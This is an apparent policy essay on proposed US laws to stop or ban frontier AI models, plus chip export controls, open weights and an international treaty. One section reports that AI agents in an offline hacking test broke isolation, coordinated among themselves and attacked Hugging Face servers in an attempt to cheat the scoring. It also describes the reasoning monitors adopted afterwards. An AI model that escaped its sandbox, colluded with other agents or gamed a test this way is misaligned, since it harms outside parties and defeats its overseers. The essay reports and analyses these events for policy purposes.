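Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

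The Secretary would not face the requirement to try a milder measure first, which defeated most of the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A model that might help someone start an epidemic in three years arguably poses such a risk today. This definition would let a Secretary act early, but it could also provide grounds for an order against many frontier models.

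The bill's main weakness is late court review. If a developer received a provisional order on 1 March and requested a hearing on 11 March, it might wait until 10 April for a decision. No court could consider whether the evidence justified the shutdown until a final order followed. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, the developer might never get that review. The order that took Fable offline in June lasted only 18 days, so it too could have gone unreviewed under this procedure.

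On the other hand, section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as foreign spying. But this rule would apply whenever catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason, so a court could examine the official's actual reasons.

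### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban *artificial superintelligence*, AI that is more capable than people at most mental work. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they cited the Hugging Face attack when they first announced the plan. They introduced a bill to do so on 23 September.

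*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a way to review models. The department would also monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence.

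After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, so the bill combines a ban with premarket approval (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Some AI company employees support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

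The main argument for the bill is that nobody can recall a system that has already escaped human control, so Congress has to act before anyone builds one. The argument against it is that a pause would delay useful medicines and software, perhaps for years, because Congress would have to create and staff a department before development could resume. An American pause might also let foreign developers catch up.

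### Two other bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a narrower check in 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that their bill would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer took part in an Energy Department testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists the dangers the tests would cover, including loss of control, foreign use of models as weapons and "scheming behavior". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

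Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

| Bill | What triggers action | Who decides | Evidence needed | Appeal |
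|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary judgement, then a written finding | A hearing, then a federal court once there is a final order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superhuman ability, or the ability to disempower humanity | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Evidence of what the system can do | None described in the sponsors' summary |
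| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deployment of a model above 10²⁶ operations without joining the tests | Energy Secretary | Failure to take part | General administrative law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security Secretary | A qualifying incident | General administrative law |

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes the triggers for the Kill Switch Act. The Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Under general administrative law, a company can usually challenge an agency's final decision in court, unless Congress provides another route.

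The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be the easiest to enforce, because officials would only have to show that a developer had skipped the tests. But according to Legisletter, the bill's condition is that developers take part in the tests, so a developer could apparently do badly and still release its model. The Kill Switch Act would also require little guesswork, because officials can count deaths and damage, but they would have to wait for 10 deaths or $100 million in damage unless they noticed a loss of control first.

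### Defining the thing to ban

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* notes that some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person in every area, define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. The essay argues that such a law could never work in time, because nobody could prove a violation until the disaster had happened. It recommends that lawmakers ban specific abilities that AI would gain earlier, such as copying itself without help or systematically deceiving people. Arms control works this way, with thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

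This is good advice, but AI has no equivalent of plutonium, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends largely on physics, while computation thresholds go out of date. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take only 7.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and a model with that ability would no longer meet the FRONTIER Act's definition. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. That protects small companies from gradually coming under the law, but only Congress could then respond if smaller models became dangerous. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) shows that senators were already using the 10²⁶ figure two years earlier, but their bill would have had the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to the definition every two years.

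Defining superintelligence by what it can do has the opposite problem. The law stays current as the technology changes, but nobody can be sure which systems it covers. In the sponsors' first summary, a system qualified if it could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release introducing the bill described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity, an ability that no safe test could demonstrate directly.

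An imaginary model called Heron has 400 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ operations to improve it by trial and error.

The FRONTIER Act adds later training to a model's total, so Heron's total is 1.12 × 10²⁶ operations and its developer is covered. If a rival trains a smaller model called Wren on Heron's answers, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, Wren is not covered even if it does as well as Heron on every test.

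Whether the proposed ban covers a model can depend on which people officials compare it with. Suppose they test Heron in ten domains, and it beats an average professional in seven but the best experts in only three. Under the first summary, Heron would probably count as superintelligence whichever comparison officials used. Under the later wording, it would be illegal if officials compared it with average professionals and legal if they compared it with the best experts. The results would be the same for Wren, which is the main advantage of this approach.

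Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secure systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. These are closer to the early warning signs the lawyer's essay asks for, and officials could test for them. The law firm does not explain whether a system must meet all of the criteria. If one were enough, the ban might cover models already in use, because the sponsors say that AI can now hack into computers and automate AI research. But a developer could avoid the ban by removing one ability if a system had to meet every criterion.

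A sensible statute would probably use computation to decide which models officials examine, then use tests to decide which ones they stop. It would also let officials raise or lower the computation threshold. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez avoided the definition problem in another bill by proposing to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive law (Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). An inspector can easily recognise a data centre, but the halt would affect hospitals' AI services as well as dangerous models.

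### Is a model speech?

American courts have treated some software as speech, which the First Amendment protects. In the 1990s officials told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel held that the licensing rules were an unlawful *prior restraint*, a restriction that stops speech before it happens. The opinion is not a binding precedent, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they decided it.

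*Junger v. Daley* (2000), from a different appeals court, is a stronger precedent. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts should also consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. That rationale for protection fits a model's weights poorly, because they are billions of numbers that no programmer can read as an explanation, although researchers do share and study them.

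The law on a chatbot's answers is less settled. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the judge declined to treat them as protected speech so early in the case, and the settlement left the question open. Even if a chatbot has no rights, its users may have a right to receive information, and people who publish its output have rights of their own. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content after a satirist challenged it.

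The government's risk of losing in court depends on what an order stops and why. Officials could most easily defend an order to halt a training run, or to disconnect a model that was hacking computers on its own, because neither order is aimed at ideas. They would have more trouble defending an order against a model for explaining how to make a nerve agent, because courts apply their strictest test to rules aimed at the content of speech and ask whether a narrower rule would work. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by excluding risks from information that is already public and by letting the Secretary restrict particular uses rather than the whole model.

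Two older cases suggest that judges would take a serious danger into account. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut down TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, although 170 million Americans used it to speak and listen. The justices accepted Congress's concern about a foreign rival collecting Americans' data, but they did not approve a ban based on what people said in the videos.

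### Fair procedure and clear authority

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair hearing. In an emergency, the hearing can come after the government acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because its owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The FRONTIER Act gives the official who issued the order 30 days to make a decision. A court might accept this for a model that could kill thousands of people, but a quicker hearing before an independent judge would make the bill easier to defend in court.

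The bill lets a developer go to court at any time to argue that section 8 itself violates the Constitution. It is less clear whether a developer could also go at any time to argue that a particular provisional order punished it for its political views. The distinction matters because Anthropic won a ruling of that kind in California in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The superintelligence ban raises a different problem of fairness. A criminal law must be clear enough for people to obey. A researcher facing 20 years in prison needs to know before a training run whether the model will be illegal, but developers often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. Congress could reduce this problem by punishing people for skipping required tests or continuing after a warning, both of which they can avoid.

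Congress also has to say plainly that an official may stop a model. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic and political importance. Halting an industry's best products could well qualify. An official who relied on an old export statute would have to argue that Congress had meant it to cover chatbots. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, specifies which models it covers, which official may act and what that official may do. The government could still lose if a court found the evidence inadequate.

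### Who may be stricter than Congress?

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a single federal framework. Within a week, members of Congress introduced a bill to deny the order funding. BillTrack50 lists it as the States' Right to Regulate AI Act. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so overriding the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would normally take an act of Congress.

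Section 9(b) of the July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the three state laws as the section's targets. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

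Lawyers call this kind of preemption a ceiling, because states cannot go above the federal standard. Suppose federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident and Illinois requires a report within 72 hours. A ceiling would void the Illinois deadline. If the federal standard were instead a floor, Illinois could keep its stricter deadline, but developers in a state that allowed 30 days would still have to report within 15.

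Supporters of a ceiling want to avoid what Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) calls a "patchwork" of state laws. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the country, so the strictest state can end up making policy for everyone. Fifty sets of audits would also be expensive, and state officials lack the access to classified weapons information that federal officials have.

Supporters of a floor reply that states have passed laws while Congress has not, and that a weak federal ceiling would leave nobody able to improve on it. The three existing state laws are also too similar to form much of a patchwork yet. The FRONTIER Act itself draws on earlier state work, since its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, which CounselStack reproduces. The best compromise might be a ceiling for paperwork, such as report formats, and a floor for safety requirements.

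The July text may also have an accidental gap. A state law that prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's original bill did, would not obviously be a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. States might therefore lose the power to demand an audit but still be able to ban a model, although a developer would surely argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal law.

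The dispute crosses party lines. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* describes a 2025 House bill that would have temporarily blocked certain state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar moratorium from a budget bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June 2026.

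After the November elections, Trahan began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum standard for state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would displace only state laws that are less strict. The bill would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

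### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Any of the four bills that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bills will also compete with other proposals. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, and Senator Mark Warner has proposed federal testing of AI models. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, will join the House.

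Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need four Republicans there. Trump could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted in favour. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He therefore seems very unlikely to sign a ban. He has not ruled out every check on AI companies, and the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Trahan's rewrite may please Democrats who want to protect state laws, but she will still need Republican votes, and some of the bill's Republican supporters joined because it promised one national standard.

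## Models that are never sold, already copied or made abroad

OpenAI never planned to sell the AI model most responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so product law gave officials no reason to look at it beforehand. Product law also does little about copies that people have already downloaded, and a national ban may just send customers to a foreign supplier. Some governments have therefore tried to act earlier, on the chips and data centres that developers need.

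### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several of the company's models could hack. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) were supposed to work alone and offline, but many found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched other companies' computers for help in cheating on the test.

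In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined it to help the group, although OpenAI reports that some refused. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had reached their answers, so they gained nothing from the attack.

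Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for its internal systems. They also broke into an application run by a customer of another cloud company, and later took control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers. An alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

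OpenAI protected its customers better than it protected Hugging Face. In a later experiment, its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when they ran with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT. A hacking test has to measure what a model can do without such restraints, so OpenAI had some reason to leave them off. But it also left off its monitoring of the agents' reasoning, even though monitoring would hardly have interfered with the test. The company believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this may be too optimistic because it improved them using what it learned from the incident.

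Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, but they say it removed nothing important without explanation. Their work did not cover the warnings OpenAI missed. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp what it meant.

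### Does the law reach inside a laboratory?

The usual product rules did not help, because a regulator could not withdraw a model that no customer had, and OpenAI would never have applied for approval to sell it. American drug law had a similar gap until the thalidomide case led Congress to give the FDA control over trials as well as sales.

The EU's AI Act is ambiguous about models that are never sold. Lawyers disagree about its exemption for testing before sale, and Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, can be read in two ways. It exempts a developer's purely internal use of its own model if that use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. But the next sentence of the recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

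OpenAI's position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also tested, than for the internal model. Sol agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and OpenAI had started supplying its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners in June.

California's SB 53 covers internal use more clearly. Large developers' safety frameworks must address catastrophic risk from models the developers use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk. But the Hugging Face attack fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, and California could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict internal use, but only if the risk was catastrophic and imminent.

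A person who did what the agents did could go to prison, but American computer-crime law generally requires intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. Hugging Face would have a better chance suing for negligence. The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) might suit the facts best. In that case, water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held that someone who keeps something likely to do harm if it escapes must pay for the damage, even if he was careful. American courts apply a related rule to activities such as blasting. If they extended it to dangerous AI tests, a developer would be liable whether or not it ever sold the model, but only after the harm was done.

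### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's use, ban abusers or withdraw it, as Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can also remove the model's safeguards. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone put them on a file-sharing network. Meta claimed copyright and sent takedown notices, but the copies kept spreading.

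Officials still have some power over open-weight models because the strongest ones need expensive servers, which most customers rent from a hosting company. That power weakens as smaller models improve. The research group Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models small enough to run on a home computer match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

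How long a ban on a closed model can keep its abilities out of reach depends on how far behind the open models are:

| Test | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
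| Hacking index, Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI thinks the gap in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is longer than AISI's shortest one, but the groups used different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened again.

The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with ones whose questions are private, and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public ones show. The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI warns that its own result does not predict how soon open models will match the large gains in hacking ability that closed models made in April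 2026.

Suppose a government withdraws a model with a dangerous new hacking ability on 1 March, the day of its release. Based on the figures in the table, an open-weight model with similar ability would appear between July and October. A hospital that takes six weeks to test and install a set of security fixes could install three to five sets in that time, but the delay has little value if defenders don't use it.

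The ban might gain more time than this if the followers learn partly by training on the leading model's answers, because withdrawing that model would slow them down too. It would gain less if the order came months after release. It also would not stop the next open-weight model from abroad, where developers already release such models, including China's GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek.

### Customers who go elsewhere

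Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks in April 2023, an early test of what customers do when they lose a model. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around blocks rose at the same time.

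Those programmers had few good alternatives to ChatGPT, but programmers today have many. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its customers. The substitutes can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one of its long hacking tests cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the two Claude models that GLM-5.2 most resembled.

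Suppliers are quick to pursue customers a rival has left behind. When OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai, the maker of GLM) offered them free credits or help moving their software.

This is a serious objection to a ban by a single country. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with hacking in the joint test, so a government that bans only its own companies' models may push some users towards models with weaker safeguards. The objection is weaker for the most dangerous abilities, because the foreign substitutes by definition don't have them yet.

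Governments have also tried to keep a foreign model out. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its app quickly became one of the most downloaded in the world. Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred the app from government devices.

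These measures removed the app from Italian and South Korean app stores and kept many officials' data off Chinese servers. But South Koreans who already had the app could keep using it, and others could use the website. The weights were also free to download, and within about ten days of R1's release Microsoft and Amazon were offering it on their own servers, sometimes to customers in countries that were restricting the app. This was a reasonable result for privacy law, because the data no longer had to go to China, but the measures would have failed if governments had wanted to block what R1 could do.

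### Controlling the chips

Unlike weights, advanced chips are expensive physical goods that can't be copied over the internet, and only a few companies can make them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the best AI chips to China.

Smugglers have evaded this rule on a large scale, though the exact scale is unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that recent Nvidia chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the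 case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts what they can buy from American suppliers.

Chinese companies could not buy the chips, but they also had the easier and apparently legal option of renting time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites one industry source's guess that hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached Chinese-linked firms abroad during a period of unclear rules.

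The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to a large amount of computing power. Sellers therefore have to find out who their customers' customers are. Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Data centres that already serve companies from arms-embargoed countries have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

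National Law Review calculates that the threshold corresponds to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that in training, so 757 chips, one fewer than the threshold, would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model from January 2026, took only 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the same chips could do that in a little over seven months. So the limit would stop a company from renting enough computing power in one place to train the very largest models, but the company could still train a good one.

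The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not left the country. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The government's order against Fable had the same legal problem.

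The evidence suggests that the controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power without stopping them. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth as much computation as GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5 came out. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure that.

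Chip controls are also meant to keep military and intelligence capabilities from rival states, a purpose other than safety, and BIS adjusts them as American trade policy changes. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began to review applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. By May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. The November rule also formally abolished the export category for model weights, which the administration had never enforced.

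### Reports and licences

A government can also require developers to report large training runs. President Biden ordered this in 2023 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which may be before training ends. Reporting costs little, and officials learn which models exist, but not how they behave. For example, officials would not have learned from a report on OpenAI's internal model that its agents were leaving one another messages.

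Licences for large data centres would go further, because officials could inspect what happens inside whether or not the developer sells anything. Nuclear regulators license reactors in much the same way. Officials could easily find the largest sites. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100 chips and around 40 megawatts of power, as much as 33,000 American homes use. A data centre that size needs a grid connection and usually planning permission.

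OpenAI has already adopted some rules that a licence could make compulsory. It now monitors the reasoning of its strongest models in every training run and test that involves tools. When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The policy is voluntary, so OpenAI can drop it at any time.

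A licence would work much better for training models than for running them. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a few rented servers that look like anyone else's.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, thinks only an international agreement would be enough. In 2025 its researchers published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of the number used to train Kimi K2.5. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of little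 use for training.

Verification is the most obvious difficulty. Inspectors could watch chip factories and large data centres, but they would also have to find the chips already in circulation. Estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China in a single year differ by a factor of more than ten. No instrument can detect a secret training run from hundreds of miles away, the way air-monitoring stations detected illegal CFCs. Violators would also need fewer and fewer chips as algorithms improved.

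To deal with better algorithms, MIRI proposes banning research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The objection about state power is strongest against this ban. A government can count chips without learning much about anyone's opinions, but to enforce a ban on research it would have to watch what scientists study and publish. An official could easily misuse that power against critics or business rivals. In the United States, the ban would also face a stronger free-speech challenge than an order to stop a training run.

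The coalition would also have to decide what to do about countries that refuse to join. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which could start the kind of war that arms treaties are meant to prevent. A milder option, modelled on the Montreal Protocol, is to refuse to trade with outsiders. A country without access to advanced chips would struggle to train a frontier model today, but the threat of cutting off chips will weaken as more countries learn to make them.

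MIRI's researchers think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will does not yet exist. The agreement would require the United States and China to give each other's inspectors access to their most valuable computers, while American export rules still treat China's use of such computers as a military threat.
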